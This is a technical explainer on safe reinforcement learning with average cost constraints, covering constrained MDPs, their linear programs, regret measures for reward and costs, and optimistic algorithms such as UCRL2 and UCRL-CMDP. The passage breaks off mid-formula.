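# Safe reinforcement learning under average cost constraints: regret bounds for reward and costs

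## What problem does the agent have to solve?

Safe reinforcement learning under average cost constraints is a topic in machine learning theory about an agent that learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, earns a reward and incurs one or more costs. It does not know beforehand how its actions will change the state, and the environment is never reset. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the long-run average of each cost at or below a set threshold. An algorithm by Altman and Schwartz (1991) had a guarantee only in the limit of infinite time. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) opened the subject in its present form by proving bounds on an agent's losses after a finite number of steps.

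The costs represent whatever a designer wants to limit. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) mentions collisions in autonomous driving, damage by robots, harm to patients and unsafe output from language models. Singh and colleagues consider a battery-powered radio that sends data packets over an unreliable channel and holds them in a queue until they get through. Higher transmission power makes success more likely but drains the battery faster. The state is the queue length and the channel condition, the action is the power level, the reward is minus the power used, and the cost is the queue length, with a threshold on its average. A sensible policy uses power when the queue is long or the channel is good and saves it otherwise. But the agent does not know in advance how reliable the channel is, so it has to transmit to find out which policy keeps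 the queue short enough.

Such an agent tries to learn the policy that would be best if it already knew the dynamics, so we measure its learning against that policy.

### Tasks that never end

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a finite number of states, S, and actions, A. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) and moves the agent to state s′ with probability p(s,a,s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Under a stationary policy, the agent's choice may be random but depends only on the current state. If the agent keeps to one stationary policy, its path is a Markov chain, which means it moves between states with fixed probabilities.

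Many tasks, such as games, break naturally into episodes that each begin afresh. An agent in such a task can maximise its total reward per episode. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of tasks that do not break up this way: routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock, and controlling the temperature of a data centre. In these tasks the total reward can grow without limit, and two policies that both earn an infinite total are hard to compare.

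The usual way to make an endless sum of rewards finite is discounting. The designer picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. If the designer discounts costs the same way, a policy can delay its costs so long that they barely affect the total.

Naik and colleagues show how discounting can change the problem. In their small example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both branches take equally long to return to the choice, the delayed reward yields twice as much per step, but an agent with a small discount factor still takes the 1. A discount factor close enough to one fixes this, by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell's that *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward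 Criterion* (2021) also invokes, but how close it must be depends on the dynamics, which the agent does not know. Naik and colleagues also object that under discounting there is usually no best policy among those a neural network can represent. This objection does not apply to models small enough to list every state in a table, where one policy is best from every state, but the problem of choosing the discount factor remains.

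The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step:

average reward of π = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × the expected sum of r(s_t, a_t) over T steps under policy π.

Average cost is defined the same way, with c in place of r. In a long-run average, a reward at step ten million counts as much as one at step ten, but no finite stretch of behaviour affects the result. An agent that incurs costs for a million steps and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaved perfectly throughout, so a theory of learning also needs a measure of what happens during learning.

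Learning is also harder without resets. An episodic learner that tries a bad policy is soon reset, while an agent in a continuing task starts each new policy in whatever state the last one left it. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, observe that almost all recent work on learning with cost constraints had studied episodic or discounted settings, and they describe the average-reward setting as much more challenging.

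### The constrained problem and its linear program

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds M costs c₁, …, c_M to the model, each with a threshold τᵢ. The agent must find a policy that maximizes the average reward while keeping the average of each cost cᵢ at or below τᵢ. The search covers all policies, including those that use the whole past, for which the running averages may not converge. Singh and colleagues therefore evaluate policies pessimistically, using the lowest value that the average reward keeps approaching (its limit inferior) and the highest value that each average cost keeps approaching (its limit superior).

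Theoretical work usually assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, with values between 0 and 1, and that only the transition probabilities are unknown. Yu and colleagues, among others, require the average of a utility g to stay at or above a level b, which is equivalent to keeping the average of the cost 1 − g at or below the threshold 1 − b.

In an MDP without constraints the agent can settle on a best action state by state, by dynamic programming. A threshold ties the states together, because cost incurred in one state uses up an allowance that the agent could have spent in another. The standard way around this is to stop thinking about actions and think about shares of time. The occupation measure μ(s,a) of a stationary policy is the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Average reward and average costs are then plain weighted sums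 of μ, and the search for a policy becomes a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) | the average reward |
| Cost constraints | Σ μ(s,a) cᵢ(s,a) ≤ τᵢ, for each cost i | no average cost exceeds its threshold |
| Flow balance | Σₐ μ(s,a) = Σ μ(s′,b) p(s′,b,s), for each state s | the share of time in s equals the rate of arrivals in s |
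| Normalisation | Σ μ(s,a) = 1, with every μ(s,a) ≥ 0 | the shares of time add up to one |

Only the flow balance involves the dynamics. It rules out solutions in which the agent spends all its time in the best state without having to reach it.

To follow a solution μ, the agent picks action a in state s with probability μ(s,a) / Σ_b μ(s,b), which is the fraction of its time in s spent on a under μ. If the agent spends no time in a state under μ, it can take any action there. The program has S × A unknowns, and standard software solves it quickly.

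The method is exact if every stationary policy settles into a single set of states (the unichain condition). Each stationary policy's occupation measure then satisfies the flow balance and the normalisation, and each μ that satisfies them is the occupation measure of some stationary policy. An agent that remembers its whole history can therefore do no better than one that looks only at the current state. In the wider class of weakly communicating models, some solutions are not the occupation measure of any stationary policy.

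Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of the theory with known dynamics. According to Routledge's list of contents, it covers the occupation measure, the linear program and its dual, and the number of randomisations an optimal policy needs, for both discounted and average costs. It also has a chapter on controlling a queue. Most of the basic facts used in the learning papers come from this book.

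### Two states, two actions

Singh and colleagues use a tiny model to show how an ordinary learning algorithm breaks a cost limit. It also serves to show what a solution looks like. In state 2 the agent earns reward 1 and incurs cost 1 at every step; in state 1 it earns and pays nothing. From state 2 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.5 whatever it does. In state 1 it has a choice: action 0 takes it to state 2 with probability 0.5, and action 1 takes it there with probability 0.8. (Singh and colleagues leave this last number general.)

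Suppose a policy moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 with probability x, and let w be the long-run share of time the agent spends in state 2. In the long run the agent crosses equally often in both directions, so (1 − w)x = 0.5w, which gives w = x/(x + 0.5). Reward and cost come only from state 2, so w is both the average reward and the average cost. It equals 0.5 if the agent always takes action 0, and 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615, if it always takes action 1.

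With the threshold now at 0.55, the linear program has three unknowns that matter: u = μ(1,0), v = μ(1,1) and w, the fraction of time spent in state 2 under either action. The program maximises w subject to w ≤ 0.55, 0.5u + 0.8v = 0.5w, and u + v + w = 1. The agent can attain w = 0.55, the most the cost constraint allows. Substituting this value gives u + v = 0.45 and 0.5u + 0.8v = 0.275, so v ≈ 0.167 and u ≈ 0.283. In state 1, the agent should therefore take action 1 with probability 0.167/0.45, or about 37%.

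| Probability of action 1 in state 1 | Chance of moving from state 1 to 2 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.37 | 0.611 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

Neither pure policy solves the problem, because action 0 leaves a tenth of the allowance unused and action 1 exceeds it. Without the threshold, there would always be an optimal policy that never randomises, so the need to randomise comes entirely from the constraint. An agent that keeps track of time could avoid randomising by alternating long blocks of the two pure policies, using action 1 for about 43% of all steps, but that policy would not be stationary.

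How much randomising a problem needs depends on the number of costs. The flow balance and the normalisation give S independent equations, and there are M cost constraints, so the linear program has an optimal solution with at most S + M positive entries. If the resulting policy visits every state, each state needs at least one of those entries, which leaves at most M for additional actions. In the example, S + M = 3, and u, v and w are all positive. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) contains the corresponding theorem for discounted rewards, which says that an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation would use.

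### The price of a threshold

If the designer relaxes the threshold in the example from 0.55 to 0.56, the best average reward also rises from 0.55 to 0.56. The multiplier of the threshold is the increase in the best average reward per unit of extra permitted cost, and here it equals 1.

The multiplier can also be understood as a penalty per unit of cost. Suppose we remove the threshold and instead subtract λ from the agent's reward for each unit of cost above τ and add λ for each unit below, so that its reward at each step becomes r − λ(c − τ). Let D(λ) be the best average reward the agent can reach in this unconstrained problem. D(λ) is never below the best constrained reward, because a policy that respects the threshold incurs no net penalty. Some λ makes the two equal, a result called strong duality, and that λ is the multiplier. With several costs, each has its own multiplier, which is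 zero if the threshold does not bind. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 would not bind, since even action 1 stays below it.

For the threshold of 0.55, the adjusted average is (1 − λ)w + 0.55λ. If λ is below 1, the agent maximizes this by making w as large as possible, so it always takes action 1. If λ is above 1, it always takes action 0. At the correct value, λ = 1, the term in w disappears and every policy scores 0.55, which leaves the agent indifferent between its actions. The agent therefore can't work out from λ alone that it should choose action 1 with probability 37%, and needs the threshold to find that probability.

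Prices can get out of hand if the threshold leaves no slack. A strictly feasible policy is one whose average costs all lie below their thresholds by a positive margin; the assumption that one exists goes by the name of the Slater condition. Always taking action 0 is such a policy in the example, with a margin of 0.05. Its use is to cap the multipliers. At the right price no policy scores better than the optimal reward r*, and the strictly feasible policy scores its own reward plus a refund of at least the margin times the sum of the multipliers. Hence

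sum of the multipliers ≤ (largest reward − smallest reward) / margin.

The bound is crude. In the example, it gives 1/0.05 = 20, but the true value is 1. Replacing the extreme rewards with the actual average rewards gives (0.55 − 0.5)/0.05 = 1. Singh and colleagues use the bound to show how much reward the agent can lose when the designer lowers the cost thresholds for safety. If the designer lowers every threshold by at most d, the best average reward falls by at most d times the right-hand side, where the margin is measured against thresholds that already allow for the tightening.

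If the threshold were exactly 0.5, always taking action 0 would still solve the problem, but no policy would have any slack. Every multiplier from 1 upwards would then work equally well, so the multiplier would have no upper bound. Yu and colleagues show that strong duality still holds in such cases, even for weakly communicating models. Their learning algorithm needs the Slater condition only to bound the multiplier.

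### How policies connect the states

In the two-state model, the averages do not depend on where the agent starts. Results on learning differ mainly in how strong a version of this property they assume. A state is transient under a policy if the agent eventually leaves it for good. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent, once inside, never leaves and keeps revisiting.

A model is ergodic if, under every stationary policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and its visits don't recur in a fixed cycle (the chain is irreducible and aperiodic). The two-state example is ergodic. In an ergodic model, the agent keeps visiting every state whichever stationary policy it follows. This makes learning much easier, but ergodicity is a strong assumption.

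A model is unichain if every stationary policy has just one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. For example, suppose an agent in a hall chooses which side room to enter, and always returns to the hall within a few steps. It can avoid a particular room forever, but every policy brings it back to the hall, so each policy has only one recurrent class. Singh and colleagues assume that the model is unichain. They also rely on the distribution over states converging to its long-run form at a geometric rate, which requires the chain to be aperiodic, meaning that its visits to states don't follow a fixed cycle.

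A model is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. Two rooms joined by an open door form a communicating model, because the agent can always cross. But the agent can also stay where it is forever, and that policy has a different average in each room, so the unichain condition fails.

A weakly communicating model may also contain states that are transient under every policy. For example, if the two rooms had a porch whose door locked behind the agent, the agent would pass through the porch once and never return, whatever it did. The best unconstrained average is still the same from every starting point, but a particular policy's average may depend on where the agent starts.

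Every ergodic model is unichain, and every unichain model is weakly communicating. Communicating models also lie between the ergodic and weakly communicating classes, but neither the communicating nor the unichain class contains the other. The hall with a porch is unichain but not communicating, while the two rooms are communicating but not unichain. Models outside all these classes have irreversible choices. If the porch had two doors, each leading to a different house with no way back, the agent would have to choose before it had seen either house. No learning algorithm can avoid this problem, which is why Chen and colleagues note that learning requires at least a weakly communicating model, even without cost constraints.

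### Measuring the connections

Regret bounds depend on numbers that describe how quickly the agent can move between states, or how much its current state matters. Two of these, the mixing time and the hitting time, apply to ergodic models. The mixing time, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the number of steps after which the agent's distribution over states is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution (summing the absolute differences over the states), for the slowest policy and the worst starting state. In the two-state example it is 2. The hitting time is the largest value of 1/μ(s) over all policies and states, where μ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s. Since 1/μ(s) is also the average time between visits to s, the hitting time measures how long the agent may have to wait to return to a rarely visited state. In the example it is 2.6, for state 1 under action 1.

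The term "mixing time" can be misleading, because Singh and colleagues use it for the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach one state from another, which is a kind of hitting time. In a unichain model, a policy may never reach some states, so their proof applies this quantity only to states that the policy visits in the long run.

The diameter D is based on the fastest policy for each trip between two states, instead of the slowest. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter for learning without constraints. For any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. In the example, the slowest trip is from state 2 to state 1, which takes 2 steps on average, so D = 2. A model is communicating if its diameter is finite. For the two rooms with an open door, the diameter is 1 if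 crossing takes a single step. But an agent that stays in one room never visits the other, so the hitting time is infinite and any bound that contains it is useless.

The bias function h describes the lasting advantage of one starting state over another under a given policy. If g is the policy's average reward and is the same from every state, h satisfies

h(s) + g = the expected reward in s + the expected value of h at the next state.

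The equation determines h only up to a constant, so the relevant quantity is its span, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Under action 1 in the example, the equation for state 1 is h(1) + 0.615 = 0.2h(1) + 0.8h(2), which gives h(2) − h(1) ≈ 0.77. Over its whole future, an agent that starts in state 2 collects about 0.77 more reward than one that starts in state 1, although both have the same long-run average. Each cost also has its own bias function.

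The span matters for learning because an agent that slightly misjudges where an action leads will misjudge the action's value by roughly the size of that error times the span. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, recall that without constraints the span of the optimal bias function is at most the diameter D and can be far smaller. For instance, if all rewards are equal, the span is zero regardless of the model's size. If a weakly communicating model has states that the agent cannot return to after leaving, D is infinite but the span is still finite. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, bound the span in such models by a one-way diameter, which considers only travel to the most favourable state.

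These bounds hold because, with rewards between 0 and 1, a journey of D steps forgoes at most D in reward. If another state were worth over D more than the current one, an optimal policy would go there at once. Thresholds undermine this argument, because the journey may incur more cost than they allow. The span is then hard to control in the models that the agent estimates from its data, which Chen and colleagues identify as a key difficulty of learning under average cost constraints.

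## How is performance measured when there is a reward and several costs?

To measure what happens during learning, researchers add up the agent's losses step by step. Without constraints, the standard measure is regret. Ortner (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, defines it as

regret after T steps = T × ρ* − the rewards collected in those T steps,

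where ρ* is the highest average reward that any policy can reach. If ρ* is 0.6 and the agent collects 5,700 in its first 10,000 steps, its regret is 300. That is what it lost by not knowing the dynamics from the start.

Without constraints, a learner's expected regret can be only slightly negative. Its expected total reward exceeds T × ρ* by at most the span of the optimal bias function, because its only possible advantage over the long-run average is a good starting state. In the two-state model without a threshold, the expected regret is therefore never below about −0.77. Low regret is reliable evidence of good learning only when there are no thresholds.

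### One regret for each quantity

Singh and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in 2020 and in a journal in 2023, replace the single number with a regret vector. With M costs it has M + 1 components:

reward regret = T × r* − Σ r(s_t, a_t)

regret for cost i = Σ cᵢ(s_t, a_t) − T × τᵢ

The sums run over the T steps, and r* is again the best average reward that the thresholds allow. A positive component means too little reward or too much cost. Many papers call the cost regret "constraint violation".

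The reward regret alone is misleading because r* belongs to a policy that respects the thresholds, and a learner that ignores them can beat it. In the two-state model with a threshold of 0.55, r* is also 0.55. Three ways of behaving for 10,000 steps give these expected regrets, leaving aside the small effect of the starting state:

| Behaviour in state 1 | Average reward and cost | Reward regret | Cost regret |
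|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 0 | 0.5 | +500 | −500 |
| Action 1 with probability 37% | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0.615 | −654 | +654 |

The learner that always takes action 1 has the lowest reward regret of the three, although it breaks the cost limit throughout. Reward and cost are equal at every step of this model, so a learner's reward regret and cost regret always add up to zero. Reward and cost trade off at different rates in other models, and the lower bound that Singh and colleagues prove applies to a weighted sum of the regret components.

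The same thing happens in simulations. When Singh and colleagues varied the packet arrivals in their radio example, a rival algorithm had a lower reward regret than theirs but a much larger cost regret. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) ran several algorithms ten times each for 32,000 steps. In these runs, one of Chen and colleagues' algorithms reached a negative reward regret while its cost regret grew linearly.

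### How fast the regrets grow

A typical guarantee is an upper bound on every component of the vector as a function of T. If each bound grows more slowly than T (sublinearly), the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The average reward then ends up no lower than r*, and each average cost no higher than its threshold. The two rates that recur in this subject are T^(2/3) and √T:

| Steps T | T^(2/3) | Per step | √T | Per step | Cost regret of always taking action 1 |
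|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 | 0.046 | 100 | 0.01 | 654 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 65,385 |

After 10,000 steps, the cost regret of the learner that always exceeds the threshold is not far above T^(2/3), so a single short run would not reveal the problem. The gap is clear after a million steps. Cutting the regret per step by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many steps if regret grows as √T, and 1,000 times as many if it grows as T^(2/3).

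These figures leave out constants, which can be large. In *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024), the proof of a √T bound includes the term 49·D·S·√(AT)·log(AT). For the two-state model, where D, S and A are all 2, this term is about 4 million after a million steps, even though a learner can lose at most 1 per step, or 1 million in total. The term falls below the maximum possible loss, T, only after about 24 million steps. The rates are therefore useful for comparing how algorithms scale, but not for predicting the loss in a run of a given length.

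### Realised costs and policy averages

Two √T bounds can guarantee different things, partly because papers measure cost differently. Singh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count realised costs, the ones the agent incurs. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) use the long-run average cost of each policy the agent uses. They call an algorithm safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all these averages stay within their thresholds.

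Policy averages remove the effect of luck. In the two-state model, an agent that follows the optimal policy from its first step has no cost regret by this measure. Its realised cost regret still varies, with a standard deviation of about 44 after 10,000 steps and 445 after a million. So realised regrets fluctuate on the scale of √T even when the agent follows the optimal policy throughout.

But policy averages can also leave out costs that the agent incurs. Suppose that, in the two rooms joined by an open door, crossing has a cost of 1 and staying put has no cost. One policy goes to the left room and stays there, and another does the same with the right room. Both have an average cost of zero, but an agent that switches between them at every step crosses every time and incurs a cost of 1 per step.

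A bound on policy averages therefore carries over to realised costs only if the agent rarely changes policy or the changes add little to those costs. Singh and colleagues account for these changes in their proof by adding a fixed allowance for each episode. In *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) also bound the two parts separately and show that the averages of successive policies differ less, on the whole, as T grows.

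### Averages over runs and over environments

Singh and colleagues bound the expected value of each regret, which is its mean over all possible runs. Both expected regrets can be near zero even when one of the regrets is large in every run. Suppose a learner in the two-state model tosses a biased coin before its first step, then takes action 1 forever with probability 43.3% and action 0 forever otherwise. Its expected cost regret over 10,000 steps is 0.433 × 654 − 0.567 × 500, which is zero up to rounding, and its expected reward regret is also zero. Yet the learner never learns anything, and one of its two regrets grows linearly in every run.

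A high-probability bound, such as those of Chen and colleagues, rules out the coin-tossing learner because it must hold in all but a fraction δ of runs, where the user picks δ. It also gives a bound on the expected regret. Regret is at most T even in the runs where the bound fails, so these runs add at most δT to the mean, or 1 if δ = 1/T. A bound on the expected regret does not give a high-probability bound, because the mean can be good even when many runs are bad, as with the coin-tossing learner.

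Provodin and colleagues give a third, Bayesian type of guarantee. They treat the environment as a random draw from a prior, a probability distribution over transition models, and bound the mean regret over both environments and runs. Ortner points out that such a bound cannot be turned into a worst-case bound. Suppose T = 1,000,000 and the learner fails completely, losing 1 at every step, in environments with a total prior probability of 1 in 1,000. These environments add only 1,000, or √T, to the Bayesian regret. A Bayesian guarantee is therefore only as good as the match between the prior and the environments the agent will meet. A worst-case bound that holds for every model in the prior's range does not depend on this match, and it implies a Bayesian bound.

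### When underspending offsets overspending

The cost regret defined above is a signed total, so a stretch of low cost cancels an earlier stretch of high cost. Suppose the agent in the two-state model works in 30 blocks of 1,000 steps each. It takes action 1 throughout 13 blocks, exceeding the cost limit by about 65.4 in each, and action 0 throughout the other 17, staying 50 below the limit in each. The amounts above and below the limit both total 850, so the signed cost regret is zero. If we count only the blocks that exceed the limit, the total is 850, and it doubles whenever the agent runs for twice as long.

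Whether the offset is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. If the aim is a low average delay, a short radio queue today can make up for a long one yesterday. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite example of a car that hits a wall in one episode and cannot make up for it by driving too cautiously in the next. The paper studies episodic problems and calls the signed total "weak" regret. "Strong" regret adds up only the positive parts, so an episode whose policy stays within the limit counts as zero and does not offset violations in other episodes. A learner that alternates between unsafe and overly cautious policies can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every other episode.

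The measured violation depends heavily on where a paper takes the positive part. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) takes it once, after adding up the costs of the whole run. Costs can still offset each other within a run, but not across runs. The coin-tossing learner's expected violation is then 0.433 × 654, or about 283, instead of zero.

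Taking the positive part at every step is too strict for a limit on an average. In the two-state model, each visit to state 2 incurs a cost of 1, which is 0.45 above the threshold. The optimal policy makes about 5,500 such visits in 10,000 steps, so its total violation would be about 2,475 and would grow linearly. Provodin and colleagues' printed definition takes the positive part at every step, but their proof bounds the signed total, and their √T result can hold only for that total.

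Even "zero violation" can refer to a signed total. Yu, Bae and Lee note that in a 2022 result by Wei, Liu and Ying, it means that the expected signed total is at most zero once T is large enough. The agent may still exceed the limit at many individual steps, and in some runs its total cost may exceed the limit too. Some criteria don't let steps below the limit offset steps above it, but most of the bounds for average costs do not use them.

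### What the learner knows beforehand

A bound is also easier to achieve if the algorithm starts with more information. Most work assumes that the learner knows the reward and cost functions but not the transitions. This assumption has little effect on the rates. Chen and colleagues say that confidence sets could handle unknown reward and cost functions, and Provodin and colleagues argue that the transitions are harder to learn. Zheng and Ratliff instead assume that the transitions are known and the reward and costs are not, as with a Mars rover that knows how its actions move it but not which places are hazardous. Their algorithm also needs a safe policy to start from. Their guarantee of staying within the limits throughout learning therefore depends on information that the other algorithms lack.

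Many algorithms use T to set the length of their episodes or the width of their confidence sets. Assuming that the learner knows T is fairly harmless, because a learner that doesn't know it can run the algorithm for 1 step, then restart it for 2 steps, then 4, and so on. If a run of n steps has a regret bound of order √n, the bound on the total regret is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a learner that knows T.

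Facts about the environment are harder to obtain because they depend on the transitions that the agent is trying to learn. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues for ergodic models requires the mixing and hitting times, and their algorithms for weakly communicating models require a span. Ortner finds that guessing the mixing time increases regret more than guessing T does. One simple scheme for guessing it adds a constant to the regret that is exponential in the true mixing time.

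Papers differ in what they assume about the margin of a strictly feasible policy. Yu, Bae and Lee assume that the learner knows the size of the margin but not the policy. Aggarwal and colleagues assume only that the margin exists and exceeds a quantity that shrinks as T grows. In the two-state model, where the margin is 0.05, their theorem therefore applies only to runs of more than about 150,000 steps. Singh and colleagues need no margin for their basic bound.

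| Work | Costs counted | Bound holds | Known beforehand, besides states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Realised, signed | In expectation | Rewards, costs, T |
| Zheng and Ratliff | Average of each policy used | With high probability | Transitions, a safe policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Realised, signed | With high probability | Rewards, costs, T, and either the mixing and hitting times or a span |
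| Provodin and colleagues | Realised, signed | On average over a prior | Rewards, costs, the prior |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | Realised, signed | With high probability | Rewards, costs, T, spans, the margin |

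## Why does ordinary optimism break the cost limits, and how does UCRL-CMDP correct it?

The agent has to learn the transition probabilities while every step already counts toward both regrets. The simplest method, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, is to estimate these probabilities from experience, solve the linear program as if the estimates were exact, and follow the solution until the next update. With this method, an agent in a constrained problem may stop learning too early, or its estimated problem may have no solution.

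### Acting on current estimates

Suppose the agent in the two-state model, with a threshold of 0.55, knows every probability except the chance that action 1 takes it from state 1 to state 2. The true value is 0.8. The agent tries action 1 five times and reaches state 2 only twice (the probability of two or fewer successes is about 6%). It now estimates the chance at 0.4, which is below the 0.5 of action 0. Since it aims to spend as much time in state 2 as the threshold allows, it always takes action 0 from then on. It gathers no more data on action 1, so the estimate stays at 0.4 and the agent permanently loses 0.05 of reward per step.

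*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and Kumar, 2020) calls this the "closed-identifiability problem": the agent learns the right probabilities only for the actions its own policy takes. In the example, only an estimate that is too low can trap the agent. If it had estimated 0.95, it would have kept using action 1 and found its mistake. Lasting errors therefore tend to be pessimistic, and an agent can counteract them by favouring models that predict more reward. The paper traces one such method, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker.

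The other failure comes from thresholds that leave no slack. Suppose the threshold is exactly 0.5, which only action 0 meets, and the agent must also estimate action 0's probability. If it estimates 0.51 instead of 0.5, the estimated average cost of action 0 is 0.505, and the linear program has no solution. More data makes the error smaller, but the estimate is still too high about half the time, and it can stay too high for a stretch as long as the agent's history so far. Singh, Gupta and Shroff point out in the journal version of their work, *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), that such stretches can be arbitrarily long. With a threshold of 0.55, the estimated problem has a solution whenever the estimate for action 0 is below about 0.61, which is very likely after 100 visits.

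Altman and Schwartz (1991), in *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains*, constructed two policies that overcome these problems in the long run. As Singh and colleagues describe the method, the agent acts on its current estimates but occasionally takes random actions regardless of them, which is called forced exploration. For example, an agent could pick a random action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would never stop testing its actions, but only 1,000 of its first million steps would be forced, and this share would keep shrinking towards zero. Long-run averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in the limit, so the forced steps do not change them. Another 1991 article with the same main title, in the *Annals of Operations Research*, extends the result to several long-run criteria without assuming a prior distribution over the transition probabilities.

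These results hold only in the limit of infinite time and rely on a strictly feasible policy. The agent also takes forced actions even in states where it already knows they are bad.

### How UCRL2 explores

Jaksch and colleagues designed UCRL2 for problems without cost limits. It uses optimism instead of forced exploration, which means the agent plans as if the most favourable model consistent with its data were true. The algorithm works in episodes, each with a fixed policy, and prepares each episode in three steps.

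The agent first counts N(s,a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s. The estimate p̂(s,a,s′) is the fraction of those times in which it moved to s′. Jaksch and colleagues do not assume the rewards are known, so the agent estimates their means in the same way.

It then builds a confidence set of plausible models. A model p′ is plausible if, for every state and action,

the sum over s′ of |p′(s,a,s′) − p̂(s,a,s′)| ≤ √(14·S·log(2At/δ) / N(s,a)),

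where t is the step at which the episode starts. (For pairs that the agent has never tried, the formula uses 1 in place of N.) A similar condition applies to the rewards. Take the two-state model at step 10,000, with δ = 0.05 and 2,500 visits to action 1 in state 1. The right-hand side is then 0.39. Raising one of the two probabilities lowers the other by the same amount, so the chance of moving to state 2 can plausibly be up to 0.195 higher or lower than the estimate. The true model lies outside the set at step t with a probability of at most δ/(15t⁶), and these probabilities add up to much less than δ over all steps.

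The last step is to find the plausible model and the policy that together give the highest average reward. Jaksch and colleagues do this by treating the choice of a plausible model as part of the agent's action. Their procedure, extended value iteration, starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the update

new value of s = the largest, over actions a, of [the highest plausible reward + the highest plausible expected value of the next state].

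To compute the term for the next state, the agent moves as much probability as the set allows to the state with the highest value and takes it from the states with the lowest values. One round of updates takes about S²A operations. The procedure stops when the values of all states rise by nearly the same amount per round. That amount is approximately the optimistic average reward, and the resulting policy falls short of the optimistic optimum by at most 1/√t.

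The agent then follows the policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. Episodes therefore get longer as data accumulates, and the two-state model can have at most 83 of them in a million steps. Jaksch and colleagues want few episodes because each change of policy can increase their regret bound by as much as D, the diameter.

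Optimism leads the agent to explore without being forced to. If the true model is plausible, the planned average reward is at least the true optimum, apart from a small planning error. An agent that earns the planned average therefore loses almost nothing. If it earns less, its model must be wrong about some action it is taking, and taking that action produces the data that corrects the model. An action the agent has rarely tried has a wide range of plausible outcomes, so it looks attractive until the agent tries it enough.

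The bound on the regret follows from the width of the confidence set. At a pair that the agent has visited N times, the planned probabilities are off by roughly √(S/N). Such an error changes the planned value by at most the error times the span of the state values, and the span is at most D. Under the episode rule, the sum of 1/√N over all visits is at most about 2.4·√(SAT). Multiplying D, √S and √(SAT) gives D·S·√(AT). The full theorem has a probability of at least 1 − δ and covers all run lengths T > 1 at once:

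regret of UCRL2 ≤ 34·D·S·√(AT log(T/δ)).

### Where optimism goes wrong

With a cost limit, UCRL2 settles on the wrong policy. Singh and colleagues show this with the two-state model, where action 1's probability θ is again the only unknown. UCRL2 uses the highest plausible value of θ, which is above the true value of 0.8 with high probability. Action 1 then looks like the faster way to reach state 2, where the reward is, so the agent takes it at every visit to state 1. This policy has an average cost of 2θ/(1 + 2θ), or 0.615, which is above the threshold of 0.55.

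UCRL2 chooses action 1 because it really is the faster way to state 2, not because its estimate is wrong. An agent that knew θ exactly and ignored the threshold would do the same, and more data only reinforces UCRL2's choice. Its regret against the best unconstrained policy stays small, as the theorem guarantees, but its cost regret grows by about 65 every 1,000 steps. Cost regret also keeps growing for every other threshold below 0.615.

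Subtracting a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward in UCRL2 would not be enough to enforce the cost limits. The agent would first have to learn the correct penalty, and even that penalty would make its actions equally good, so it would not determine which one to choose. Vivek Borkar's 2005 method adjusts the penalty slowly and the policy faster, but Singh and colleagues note that it has no finite-time regret bound.

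### Planning within the thresholds

In UCRL-CMDP, Singh and colleagues leave the reward alone and put the thresholds into the optimistic planning problem. The agent again counts its visits and estimates each transition probability by a fraction. If it has never tried an action in some state, it gives every next state the same probability, 1/S. The confidence set limits each probability separately: p′(s,a,s′) may differ from p̂(s,a,s′) by at most

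ε(s,a) = √(2·log(T^b·S·A) / N(s,a)),

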